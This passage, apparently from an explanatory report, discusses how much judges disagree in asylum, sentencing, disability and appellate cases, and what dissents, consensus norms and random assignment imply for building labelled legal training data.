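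In Norris's model, each claim has a strength *r*, and a judge approves it if *r* is greater than γ + ε. The threshold γ is lower for more lenient judges, who therefore approve more claims. The term ε is the judge's error in assessing a particular claim, and the more these errors vary, the less consistent the judge is. A judge who approves exactly the strongest fifth of claims has the same approval rate as one who approves a fifth of them at random.

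Second-stage results can be used to distinguish between them. Imagine that two first-stage judges each approve 20 out of 100 randomly assigned claims. At the full hearing, 12 of the first judge's 20 succeed, but only 6 of the second's. Both judges started with a similar mix of claims, so the first was better at picking claims that a colleague would find strong. Norris checks second-stage judges by comparing how often they approve claims from strict and lenient first-stage judges. A strict judge sends on stronger claims, so the approval rate should rise more for a consistent second-stage judge than for a less consistent one.

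Norris estimates that Federal Court judges who approve the same share of claimants would still disagree about 13 percent of all claimants. Fischman's lower limit on disagreement for such a pair is zero, so their decision rates would not reveal this disagreement. It is large compared with the number of approvals, since a colleague of similar severity would reject 58 percent of the claimants whom the average judge approves. Norris also estimates that 19.4 percent of the Board's refusals would be overturned if every claimant had a full hearing, compared with the 6 percent that actually are. Many of the claims that the first judge turned away would therefore have succeeded at a hearing, and a dataset that labels them "denied" records a preliminary screening decision.

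The model also gives some evidence about why the judges disagree. Judges become more consistent with experience, most of all in their first year, and those in their first five years are less consistent when their workload is heavy. Judges appointed after a 1988 reform, which gave a committee of legal experts a veto over candidates, are more consistent than earlier appointees. Norris tentatively concludes that the judges are misjudging individual cases rather than following different ideologies or interpretations of the statute. The workload finding supports the view that some of the disagreement is error, because what the law requires doesn't depend on how busy a judge is. The effect of experience is weaker evidence, since new judges may just be learning their colleagues' habits.

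Norris can estimate consistency without knowing the right answers because the model measures how closely each judge's view of the claims matches other judges' views. A judge who was the only one on the court to apply the law correctly would therefore look erratic. The model also places all claims on a single scale of strength, so a judge who was strict about religious claims and lenient about political ones would look erratic too, even if lawyers could predict every decision.

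## Randomly assigned cases: asylum, sentencing and disability claims

Many courts assign new cases to judges at random. They do this to share the work fairly, but it also gives judges in the same court similar mixes of cases, which Fischman and Norris both relied on. If one judge grants far more claims than another over several hundred cases, the cause must be the judges or something that happened after the cases reached them.

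### Checking the lottery

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) examines how clerks in US federal criminal courts assigned cases to judges. Some clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, which they might shuffle in the dark or seal with wax to prevent tampering. Others pulled envelopes from a spinning hopper. Under random assignment, every judge in an office should get about the same shares of drug, fraud and violent cases. The paper compares these shares for each half-year from 1981 to 1993 and excludes offices where they differed too much between judges. This test removed 23 offices, including all four that reportedly didn't assign cases at random, and left 26.

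Even when cases are assigned perfectly at random, judges' grant rates will differ somewhat by chance. Two judges who would each grant half of all claims in the long run can easily be ten percentage points apart after 100 claims each. Among 79 such judges, the highest and lowest rates would typically be more than 20 points apart. To limit this chance variation, TRAC, a research organisation that obtains and publishes US government records, reports on an immigration judge only after at least 100 asylum decisions.

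Random assignment also applies only within one court. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) notes that Indian applicants tend to settle near San Francisco and New York, while most newly arrived Cubans go to Florida. Grant rates depend heavily on nationality, and lawyers are easier to find in some cities than in others. A judge in Miami may seem stricter than one in San Francisco simply because they see different applicants.

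Within a court, the main exceptions are special dockets. Some judges mostly hear the cases of people in detention, who have less time to prepare and more difficulty collecting documents. In Philadelphia, judges have denied about 99 percent of applicants who were in custody at the time of the decision and 58 percent of those the government never detained, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia’s immigration court now rejects three in four asylum cases under Trump*. A judge with a detained docket would therefore look harsher than a colleague who applied the standard in the same way.

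Where researchers can't rely on random assignment, they can try to adjust for observable differences between cases. In *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated how likely different judges were to grant asylum to an applicant with average characteristics. The chance still varied by 47 percentage points for people who had first applied to the immigration agency, and by 57 for people who first claimed asylum as a defence against deportation. But GAO could not adjust for the merits of each claim, which the courts' records leave out. Random assignment is the better method where it works, because it also balances facts that nobody recorded.

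Neither method separates a judge's view of the law from their habits, such as how much time they give a nervous witness or how closely they read the country reports.

### Refugee Roulette

The best-known study of this kind is *Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007). They collected decisions from every level of the US asylum system below the Supreme Court, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. For most comparisons of judges, they used claims from fifteen countries that produce many successful applicants. They excluded detained applicants as far as the data allowed, and so dropped all decisions by judges at two detention courts in Miami and New York.

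They then compared judges in the same court on claims from a single country:

| Court and applicants | Strictest judge granted | Court average | Most generous judge granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large with so many cases per judge; the two Los Angeles judges, for example, decided 117 and 118 Chinese claims. Nationality cannot explain the gaps either, since it is the same within each row.

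Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also counted as outliers the judges whose grant rate was more than 50 percent above or below their court's average. About a third of the judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York were outliers. This count is less informative than the gaps, because the threshold is proportional to the court's average. Miami judges granted 23 percent of claims from the fifteen countries, so a judge there who granted 38 percent was an outlier. New York's average was 52 percent, so a judge there could grant 77 percent without being one.

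Some of the strongest patterns involved factors unrelated to the applicant's danger. Female judges granted 53.8 percent of claims and male judges 37.3 percent. Among lower-level asylum officers, however, women granted slightly fewer claims than men. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6 percent of the time and those without one 16.3 percent. That gap partly reflects which clients lawyers choose, but lawyers also find witnesses and documents. Two people in equal danger could therefore have very different files, and a judge who correctly applied the standard to each file might grant one claim and deny the other.

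The authors point out in a footnote that an outlier may be the judge who decides most fairly, although the study's title suggests that the outcomes are arbitrary. They rejected quotas for judges and recommended better training and stronger appeals. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who wrote an article about the study for the *Stanford Law Review*, warned against drastic responses to the disparities, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008).

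A model can use these disparities to predict outcomes without learning any asylum law. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues correctly predicted about 80 percent of final outcomes when a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality.

### The spread twenty years later

The gaps between judges were as wide two decades later. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers about six years of decisions up to August 2025. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. In Boston, Sacramento and Arlington, each court's highest and lowest rates were about 85 percentage points apart.

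TRAC attaches several warnings to such comparisons. Judges with specialised dockets see different cases from their colleagues, so each judge's report includes the applicants' nationalities and the share who had lawyers. Large courts also tend to have wider ranges because they have more judges who could be extreme, but size doesn't fully explain the differences. In the 2024 figures, El Paso and Tucson each had five judges with enough decisions to be included, yet denial rates ranged from 14.7 to 81.0 percent in El Paso and only from 55.6 to 71.7 percent in Tucson.

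The six-year window is also a problem because random assignment balances caseloads only among judges who sit at the same time. A judge who retired in 2022 and one who started in 2024 drew from different pools of cases under different policies, which may explain some of the gap between them.

Canada has a similar pattern at the first stage of the Federal Court review that Norris later studied. In *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations*, Rehaag (2012) examined more than 23,000 applications and found that one judge let about 1 percent go forward and another let about 78 percent.

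### A new bench in 2025 and 2026

US immigration judges work for the Justice Department and are much easier to replace than ordinary federal judges. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 279 immigration judges left or lost their jobs during fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38 percent of the 735 serving at the end of fiscal 2024. Under President Biden, about 5 percent left each year. The Trump administration hired 192 permanent and 53 temporary judges in 2026. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322 had been on the bench before President Trump returned to office.

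Over the same period, the share of asylum claims that judges granted fell sharply. It was more than half at one point in Biden's term, 38.2 percent in August 2024 and 19.2 percent in August 2025. In June 2026, judges granted 5.5 percent of claims, denied 94.1 percent and gave another form of protection in the remaining 0.4 percent.

New judges cannot fully explain the decline. It began under Biden, and TRAC saw no break in the trend when the administration changed. TRAC also followed the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied asylum in a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase among those judges averaged 33 percentage points. Following the same judges removes the effect of hiring, but the law, the cases and the pressure on the judges also changed over those years. The 130 also kept their jobs through a period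 of mass dismissals, so they may not be typical of the judges serving in 2021.

The mix of cases changed. *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on the asylum lawyer's blog The Asylumist, attributes part of the rise in denials to people with very weak claims who entered under Biden and are only now reaching their final hearings. Government lawyers also used to put many weak cases on hold, so no judge ruled on them, but Philadelphia lawyers told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this practice had ended. The court there decided 1,059 claims in the first seven months of the new administration, compared with 513 in the last seven months of the old one, and its denial rate rose from 61 to 74 percent. But the number of claims that judges did not deny also rose, from about 200 to about 275. One would expect these figures if weak claims had been added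 to the usual ones.

This explains the national figures for 2026 less well, because extra weak claims would raise the denial rate without reducing the number of people who win. Judges granted asylum to 771 people in June 2026, less than a quarter of the number three years earlier, even though they were deciding more cases than before. Either strong claims had become much rarer among decided cases, or judges were denying claims that would once have succeeded.

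Changes in procedure probably contributed. An April 2025 memo encouraged judges to reject some applications without a full hearing if the applicant hadn't provided enough evidence at the start. One lawyer told the Inquirer that judges were in practice throwing out cases because of incomplete forms. A dataset would label such a case "denied", even though the judge never considered whether the applicant's fear was well founded.

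The law can also change without a new statute, because the Attorney General can issue rulings that bind immigration judges. In *Immigration Court No-Shows Increase as Backlog Falls and Asylum Denials Rise*, the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, expects such rulings to push denials higher. It also argues that policy had inflated the earlier grant rate, which would make the older labels no more neutral than the new ones. Guidance under Biden, it says, encouraged government lawyers to concede points to applicants and not to appeal when they lost.

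Judges also face pressure to decide in a particular way. MyAttorneyUSA, a law firm's website, relays reporting by *The New York Times* that officials in the White House and the Justice Department monitored individual judges' grant rates. One temporary judge, who had granted asylum far more often than the other temporary appointees, lost the job within two months. That judge wrote to Congress that a senior official had told new judges at a training session that the administration had fired almost 100 of their colleagues and was watching them closely. If this account is right, some denials reflect what a judge thought was safe to decide.

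### Agreement without accuracy

Judges who deny nearly every claim will agree with each other on nearly every claim. On a large court that grants a share *m* of randomly assigned claims, two judges can disagree in at most about 2*m*(1 − *m*) of them. This limit is 50 percent when the court grants half its claims and about 10 percent when it grants 5.5 percent. Someone who measured label quality by how often judges agreed might therefore conclude that the 2026 data were much cleaner than the 2021 data.

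Whether they are more accurate depends on how many claims the law required judges to grant. If it was 20 percent of the claims decided in June 2026, at least 14.5 percent of that month's decisions were wrong. If it was only 5 percent, nearly all of them could be right.

The training data therefore has to include the year of each decision. Suppose Judge A granted the printer's claim in 2021 and denied an identical claim in 2026. On the error reading, one of the two decisions is wrong, unless a binding ruling changed the test in between. On the distribution reading, a soft label of 0.7 might have been accurate for the 2021 bench and far too high for the 2026 bench, so the trainer has to choose which bench's judgments the model should learn. If the law leaves the printer's claim open, both decisions were lawful, and the question isn't settled just because nearly all judges now deny such claims.

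The years chosen for training and testing also affect a model's score. A model trained on decisions from 2019 to 2023 would look far too generous when tested on cases from 2026, even if it applied the "well-founded fear" standard perfectly.

### Sentencing before and after the guidelines

US federal courts have tried to reduce disagreement by replacing a standard with something close to a rule. Until 1987, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the maximum in the statute. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 set up a commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Their core is a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the defendant's criminal record on the other. Each box contains a range of months, with the top at most about 25 percent above the bottom. Judges could depart from the range only in limited circumstances.

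Anderson and colleagues used 77,201 randomly assigned cases to measure how the sentencing gap between judges changed. They expressed the gap between the average sentences of two judges in the same office as a share of the overall average. For example, if one judge's sentences average 33 months and another's 37, the gap is 4/35, or about 11 percent. Defendants who went free counted as zero months, because cases were randomly assigned before anyone knew which would end in conviction.

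The expected gap in sentence length between two judges fell from about 17 percent (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to about 11 percent (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The drop in months is proportionally smaller because sentences became longer overall. These estimates correct for chance differences in caseloads, without which the 1986–87 gap would have appeared to be 31 percent.

The guidelines may not have caused all of the decline in disparity between judges. Congress had introduced severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines. Before the reform, parole boards decided when prisoners were released, and they may already have evened out some of the differences between judges. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, also found a decline.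 They estimated that the judge's identity explained 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95. Such small percentages are compatible with large effects on individual defendants, because most of the variation in sentences comes from differences between offenses, such as forgery and armed robbery.

Before the guidelines, judges' relative severity was fairly stable, with a correlation above 0.7 between a judge's severity in one two-year period and the next. Random errors would not persist like this, so a trainer would be wrong to treat the judges' disagreements as independent errors that average out.

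In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, and two decisions in 2007 gave judges still more freedom. Yang's (2013) working paper, *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that before *Booker*, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence. After the 2007 decisions, it added 5.3 months. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), uses data on almost 400,000 defendants and also finds that the disparities doubled. Judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than colleagues who had worked under the mandatory system.

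The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compares sentencing by judges within 30 cities between 2005 and 2017. The differences between judges grew in 25 of those cities, according to VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities*.

Yang also found a weakness in random assignment. Prosecutors can add a charge with a mandatory minimum after a case is assigned, and they appear to decide whether to bring one partly based on who the judge is. Two defendants who did the same thing may therefore have different charges on file. A model trained on those files would treat the charge as a fact about the crime, although it also depends partly on the judge.

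Mandatory sentencing guidelines changed which disagreements counted as mistakes, and *Booker* changed this again. In 1986, one judge could sentence a defendant to three years and another could give five for the same crime, and both sentences would be lawful. Dworkin excluded this kind of explicit discretion from his claim that cases have right answers. Under the mandatory guidelines, if the correct range was 33 to 41 months, a five-year sentence without a valid reason for departing was an error. After *Booker*, it could be lawful again. A trainer who pooled the three periods would mix labels that need to be interpreted differently.

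Rules can also make judges agree on a bad answer. Federal law punished crack cocaine much more severely than the same amount of powder cocaine. Anderson and colleagues do not count this as disparity between judges, because every judge who followed the law would treat the two drugs differently. A measure of agreement cannot show whether the difference was justified. They similarly criticize a 1991 Sentencing Commission study, which grouped cases by the factors in the guidelines and found that sentences within each group had become more alike. This confirmed only that judges were following the guidelines. In the same way, people who check labels against a labelling manual they wrote will approve any label that follows the manual, even if the manual is wrong.

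### Disability hearings

Disability benefit claims raise the same problem in another very large system. Under the US Social Security Act, people are disabled if a medical condition that will last at least a year, or lead to death, prevents them from doing any substantial paid work. Rejected applicants can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In *Social Security Hearings and Appeals* (1978), Mashaw and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on which judge held the hearing. Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* later described the findings of *Refugee Roulette* as déjà vu.

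The agency also responded with a grid. In the late 1970s it issued tables that give a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" for each combination of a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity. Judges still have to determine those facts. If one judge believes that a claimant with back pain can stand for six hours a day and another doesn't, they will use different tables and may reach opposite results. Such a rule moves some of the disagreement from the final label to the facts that go with it.

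A review the agency published in 1982 helps separate disagreement under one standard from differences between standards. Hearing judges had allowed 64 percent of a sample of claims. The agency's Appeals Council, applying the same standards to the same claims, would have allowed 48 percent. Another group of reviewers, applying the standards for initial decisions, would have allowed only 13 percent. The larger drop came with the change of standards, so a dataset that mixed initial and hearing decisions would contain many conflicts that have little to do with disagreement among judges.

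Economists have since made use of the inconsistency. French and Song (2014), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, wanted to know how much people would work if they did not receive benefits. Successful claimants are usually in worse health than unsuccessful ones, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. French and Song relied on the fact that hearing offices assign cases to judges in rotation, so similar claimants face generous or strict judges by chance. The method requires many claimants who would win before one judge and lose before another, and whose recorded label therefore depends on which judge they get.

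## Dissents and consensus norms on multi-judge courts

The judges on a panel all answer the same question about the same facts. They talk to each other before they rule, so their votes are not independent, and many courts have a consensus norm, an expectation that judges join the majority unless their disagreement is serious. A dataset builder therefore cannot measure disagreement just by counting dissents. A dissent shows that a judge disagreed and was willing to say so publicly, but some judges who join a unanimous ruling may have disagreed and kept quiet.

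### How often judges dissent

The US Supreme Court was unanimous in 42 percent of its cases in the 2024–25 term, down from 44 percent the year before and 50 percent the year before that, according to *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025). They count a case as unanimous if no justice fully dissented. For 2025–26, City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, counted 25 unanimous rulings among 56 signed opinions (44.6 percent), compared with 24 out of 56 the previous term. The unanimity rate barely moved, although the share of cases decided 6–3 rose from 15.2 to 28.8 percent.

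The number of unanimous decisions depends on what "unanimous" means. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists 57 decisions, including 25 without a dissent, but counts 23 as unanimous because it uses the Court's own labels. In seven of those 23, the justices agreed only on the result. Those seven are unanimous for a dataset of outcomes but should be labeled as divided in a dataset of legal reasons.

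These figures also leave out most of the Court's emergency rulings, which often come without a signed opinion or a full list of votes. ProPublica's *A Troubling Milestone* (2026) reports that in the term that ended in October 2025, the Court for the first time decided more cases by secret ballot than after argument in open court. Vladeck's *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026) counts 133 emergency rulings by the full Court in the following term. Votes can also be missing in argued cases. In 2025 the justices split 4–4 over a religious charter school in Oklahoma and did not disclose how each had voted.

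Dissents are much rarer in the federal appeals courts than in the Supreme Court. Epstein, Landes and Posner's *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011) found dissents in about 2.8 percent of the cases the appeals courts decided between 1990 and 2006. The rate ranged from 1.1 percent in the Eleventh Circuit to 4.8 percent in the Sixth. Over a longer period, 62 percent of Supreme Court cases had a dissent.

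The dissent rate in appeals courts depends on which cases researchers count. In a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, 7.8 percent had a dissent. Judges rarely dissent from unpublished decisions, since in most of these courts lawyers could not cite them as precedent. A dataset of published opinions will therefore have a higher dissent rate than the courts' full caseload.

### Why a judge might stay silent

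Epstein, Landes and Posner (then a federal appeals judge) explain the low rate of dissent partly by what they call dissent aversion. Judges must write the majority opinions assigned to them, but dissents are optional, so a judge will write one only if it seems worth the extra work. A dissent also creates work for the author of the majority opinion, who will often revise that opinion in response. Colleagues may resent this and be less willing to join the dissenter's opinions in later cases.

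A dissent may influence later courts, improve the judge's reputation and make the Supreme Court more likely to take the case. Some judges also enjoy expressing their views and may dissent often if few colleagues share them.

The model predicts fewer dissents on busy courts, where judges have less time. It also predicts fewer on small courts, because the same judges sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms. It predicts more dissents on courts with a wider range of ideologies, because the judges disagree more often.

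Epstein and colleagues illustrate the model with a court of twelve judges, five appointed by presidents of one party and seven by presidents of the other. About 80 percent of randomly chosen three-judge panels will include judges from both groups. Suppose one group favours the conservative outcome in 70 percent of cases and the other in 30 percent, so the two groups disagree in 40 percent. One judge will disagree with the other two in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent of all cases. If judges in that position dissent a quarter of the time, 8 percent of all cases will have a dissent. In the remaining 24 percent where one judge disagrees, the published vote will be 3–0 even though that judge preferred the opposite result.

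The 8 percent is close to the actual rate in published opinions, but this does not confirm the model's numbers, since many other combinations would produce the same rate. The example also assumes that judges with rates of 70 and 30 percent disagree as little as possible, which is 40 percent of the time. Fischman's limits show that the two groups could disagree much more often.

A judge in the minority on a three-judge panel can sometimes prevail. If that judge feels strongly and the other two only lean the other way, one of them may switch sides to avoid ill will, and the last judge may follow. The panel would then publish a 3–0 decision for the side that two of its judges initially opposed. The majority can also narrow its reasoning or soften its language to avoid a dissent, which makes the opinion partly a compromise.

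### Testing the model

Majority opinions in the appeals courts were about 1,380 words longer when a judge dissented, after adjustment for factors such as the subject of the case and whether the panel reversed the lower court. Opinions without a dissent averaged about 3,350 words. The difference fits the claim that dissents make work for colleagues, but difficult cases probably produce both longer opinions and more dissents, and the adjustments may not fully account for that.

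The benefits of dissenting seem small. Later opinions from the same circuit never cited 72 of the 80 dissents in the sample, and opinions from other circuits never cited 75. The Supreme Court did review cases with a dissent more often, at about 9.0 percent compared with 1.7 percent of cases without one, but this comparison does not adjust for other differences between the cases.

The predictions about caseload, court size and ideology also held up when Epstein and colleagues compared twelve circuits from 1990 to 2006. A court with 10 percent more judges had a dissent rate about 6.5 percent higher, which would raise a rate of 2.8 percent to about 3.0 percent. A 10 percent heavier caseload per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7 percent lower. Circuits whose judges had a wider range of ideologies had more dissents.

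Another test of whether judges on smaller courts dissent less came in the early 1980s, when Congress split the old Fifth Circuit, which had 25 judges, into a new Fifth Circuit with 13 and an Eleventh with 12. The dissent rate in the Fifth fell from an average of 3.6 percent before the split to 1.7 percent afterwards. But ten of the 25 judges had been appointed only in 1980, so for most of the earlier period the court was not much larger than its successor. Caseloads had also risen sharply, and when the researchers included both court size and caseload, only caseload had a significant effect.

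Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, extended the analysis with another 422 dissenting opinions. Douglas Ginsburg, who had served for 27 years on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., questioned two of the book's findings in an essay with the same title. Ginsburg (2013) called "curious" both the high dissent rate the book reported for that court and the significant influence of ideology it found in the appeals courts generally.

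The caseload result matters most for training data because, like Norris's workload finding, it suggests that labels can vary for reasons unrelated to the legal standard. Suppose one judge on a panel thinks the printer's fear is well founded and the other two do not. A court with a light caseload might publish a 2–1 decision, while a busy one might publish 3–0. A model trained on vote shares would learn that her claim was weaker in the busy circuit. For the same reason, the Sixth Circuit's higher dissent rate does not show that its law is less settled than the Eleventh's.

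### Votes before publication

Private records sometimes show how judges voted before they published a decision. Morrison Waite, Chief Justice from 1874 to 1888, kept docket books of the justices' votes at their private conferences. *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein, Segal and Spaeth, 2001) compares these notes with the published decisions and shows that justices who had disagreed in conference often went on to issue a unanimous ruling. The Court's low dissent rate in that period was therefore partly due to its customs. Comparing published votes from the 1880s with those from the 2020s would overstate how much more the justices disagree now.

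Justices have also changed their votes more recently. Epstein and colleagues cite Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996), who found that at least one justice switched sides between the conference and publication in 36.6 percent of cases from the 1969 to 1985 terms. Most justices who switched joined the majority. Justice White, for example, moved to the majority in 22.5 percent of the cases where he first voted with the minority, but moved to the minority in only 3.3 percent of the cases where he first voted with the majority.

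Some justices may have switched because the majority's circulated draft opinion persuaded them that their first vote was a mistake. The published vote is then the better label, since it reflects more thought. But if a justice still disagreed and saw no point in dissenting, the private vote is better. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the direction of the switch, because both would move justices towards the majority.

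A different test is whether the results of unanimous rulings change with the Court's membership. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2012), in *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?*, examined 1,728 unanimous decisions from the 1946 to 2009 terms. About 41 percent had a conservative result. They estimate that going from five Republican-appointed justices to four would lower that share by 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and going from eight to one would lower it by 11 to 19 points. The lower estimates were not statistically significant. The relationship was clearer when they measured the justices' ideology from newspaper editorials at the time of their nominations.

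The authors conclude that ideology has a small but real effect on unanimous rulings. They suggest that a justice who disagrees will go along with the others when the ideological stakes are low. Alternatively, all nine justices may have sincerely agreed on a result when a different nine would have sincerely agreed on the opposite one. A Court with different members may also choose different cases, and the study can only partly adjust for this by controlling for which way the lower court ruled. Under any of these explanations, a 9–0 vote does not prove that the law allowed only one answer.

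### Courts that never publish votes

The Court of Justice of the European Union decides by majority, but its judges deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment without dissents or a vote count. Every judgment therefore looks unanimous in a dataset, whether the judges all agreed or the result depended on one vote. The judges serve renewable six-year terms, and supporters of secrecy argue that it protects them from pressure by the governments that appoint them.

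Some evidence of disagreement does become public. In many cases an Advocate General, a member of the court who does not vote, publishes an opinion on how the judges should decide. If the judges decide differently, the public can see that a qualified lawyer with the same file disagreed with them, but not whether the judges disagreed among themselves. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate institution, publishes votes and dissents, so researchers have used its cases to build soft labels.

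A dataset that combined the two European courts would need to mark unpublished votes as missing. If the builder gave every EU judgment a soft label of 1 or 0, a model could learn that EU law is unusually clear, when the difference is only in what the courts publish.

### How many cases are easy

It is tempting to conclude from a 3 percent dissent rate that about 97 percent of appeals are easy, meaning that any judge on the court would decide them the same way. Epstein and colleagues give a formula that shows why this doesn't follow. Let *n* be the number of judges on the panel, *p* the probability that each judge favours the party bringing the appeal, and *d* the share of disagreements that lead to a dissent. If the judges form their views independently, the probability of at least one dissent is

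*d* × [1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*]

The bracketed term is the probability that the judges disagree. For *p* = 0.7, it is 63 percent on a panel of three and 96 percent on a court of nine, so larger courts should have more dissents even if their judges are no more willing to dissent. Epstein and colleagues calculate that panel size could make the Supreme Court's dissent rate about twice that of the appeals courts. The actual rate is about seven times as high, even counting only published appeals-court opinions, so they conclude that dissent aversion must be stronger in the appeals courts.

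But this comparison uses the same values of *p* for both courts, and the Supreme Court selects many of its cases because they are hard. Some of the remaining difference could come from the cases rather than the judges' willingness to dissent.

The same problem affects any estimate of how many cases are easy. Suppose a court hears only easy cases, on which every judge agrees, and hard cases, on which each judge is equally likely to favour either side. Three judges will disagree in 75 percent of the hard cases. The table shows what share of the court's cases must be easy if its dissent rate is 3 percent.

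| Share of disagreements that lead to a dissent | Hard cases | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 96% |
| Half | 8% | 92% |
| A quarter | 16% | 84% |
| A tenth | 40% | 60% |

A 3 percent dissent rate is therefore compatible with very different courts, and the public record does not show which row is correct. Fischman's *How Many Cases Are Easy?* addresses this problem. To choose between the rows, researchers need evidence on how often judges keep their disagreement private, or on how other judges would have decided the same cases.

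The calculation also shows that unanimity can arise by chance. Even if judges published every disagreement, all three judges on a panel would happen to favour the same side in a quarter of the hard cases.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Sometimes the votes are public and complete but still do not produce a coherent label. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) analyse this problem in *The One and the Many*. It arises when a case depends on more than one issue and the judges disagree about which issue decides it.

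Suppose three judges consider the printer's claim afresh, and her country also requires printers to have a licence. To qualify for asylum, she must have a well-founded fear of persecution, and the persecution must be based on her political opinion. Judge C thinks she meets both requirements. Judge D thinks her fear is well founded, but believes the police are after her for printing without a licence. Judge E thinks the police object to her politics, but believes the risk is too small for her fear to be well founded.

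| | Is her fear well founded? | Would it be for her political opinion? | Does she qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge D | Yes | No | No |
| Judge E | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

She wins two to one on each requirement but loses her case two to one. Each judge's reasoning is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the votes are combined. The result depends on whether the court counts votes on the issues or, as American courts normally do, on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager propose that when the two methods conflict, the judges should discuss and vote on which to use.

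A similar conflict arose at the US Supreme Court in *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949). The case concerned a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. bring certain lawsuits in federal court as if they lived in a state. Three justices thought the law was valid even though the capital is not a state. Two thought it was valid because the capital counts as a state for this purpose. The other four rejected both arguments. The Court upheld the law five to four, although six justices rejected the first argument and seven the second.

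A dataset that records findings on each legal requirement, as *ImmigrationReason* does for immigration appeals, could have this problem if it included panel decisions and stored only the majority's view. The printer's row would show both requirements met and asylum denied. A model might infer that asylum has a third requirement that she failed, or ignore the row as an error. Storing each judge's answers separately solves this. All three rows for the printer's case would then be consistent with the asylum test, and the model could learn that the judges disagreed about the danger she faced and the reason for it.

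### Using a 3–0 or 6–1 vote as a label

A 3–0 decision is weaker evidence of general agreement than it appears. If 70 percent of a court's judges would grant a claim, three judges chosen at random will all favour granting it about 34 percent of the time. A soft label equal to the share of panel votes for granting the claim would then be 1, although the share for the whole court is 0.7.

Silent disagreement further weakens unanimity as evidence that a case is easy. Suppose a court hears 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, defined as before, and judges dissent in a quarter of the cases where they disagree. All the easy cases and about 81 of the hard ones will then end 3–0. A unanimous decision picked at random has a 45 percent chance of being a hard case, compared with 50 percent for a decision picked from all 200. If judges published every disagreement, the chance would fall to 20 percent. Training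 only on unanimous cases, one of the options that Steging and Zbiegień tested, therefore removes far fewer hard cases on a court with a strong consensus norm.

A 6–1 vote is more informative than a unanimous one because it shows that at least one judge who knew the file favoured the other side. Dissents seem to indicate that a case is difficult. The Supreme Court was about 7 percentage points less likely to be unanimous when a judge in the court below had dissented, according to Epstein and colleagues. But it was about 6 points more likely to be unanimous when federal appeals courts had disagreed with each other on the issue. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the Court takes such cases to settle the conflict, even if the question is technical and not very hard.

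A 6–1 vote gives a soft label of 6/7, or 0.86. If two more judges disagreed with the majority but stayed silent, the seven judges' views would give 4/7, or 0.57. On a court where judges are reluctant to dissent, 0.86 is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the majority's support among the seven. It could also be too low for the whole court if no judge outside the panel shares the dissenter's view.

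Under the error reading, the six judges' votes are not independent evidence, since some may have joined to keep the peace. A dataset builder who records only "6–1" loses the dissenting opinion, which can be more useful than the vote count for finding both errors and cases that the law leaves open. If the dissenter says the majority overlooked a binding precedent, a lawyer can check whether it did. If the dissenter accepts the majority's account of the facts and precedents but gives more weight to the cousin's imprisonment, it is more likely that the standard leaves the case open.

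## Ideological voting and conflicts between circuits

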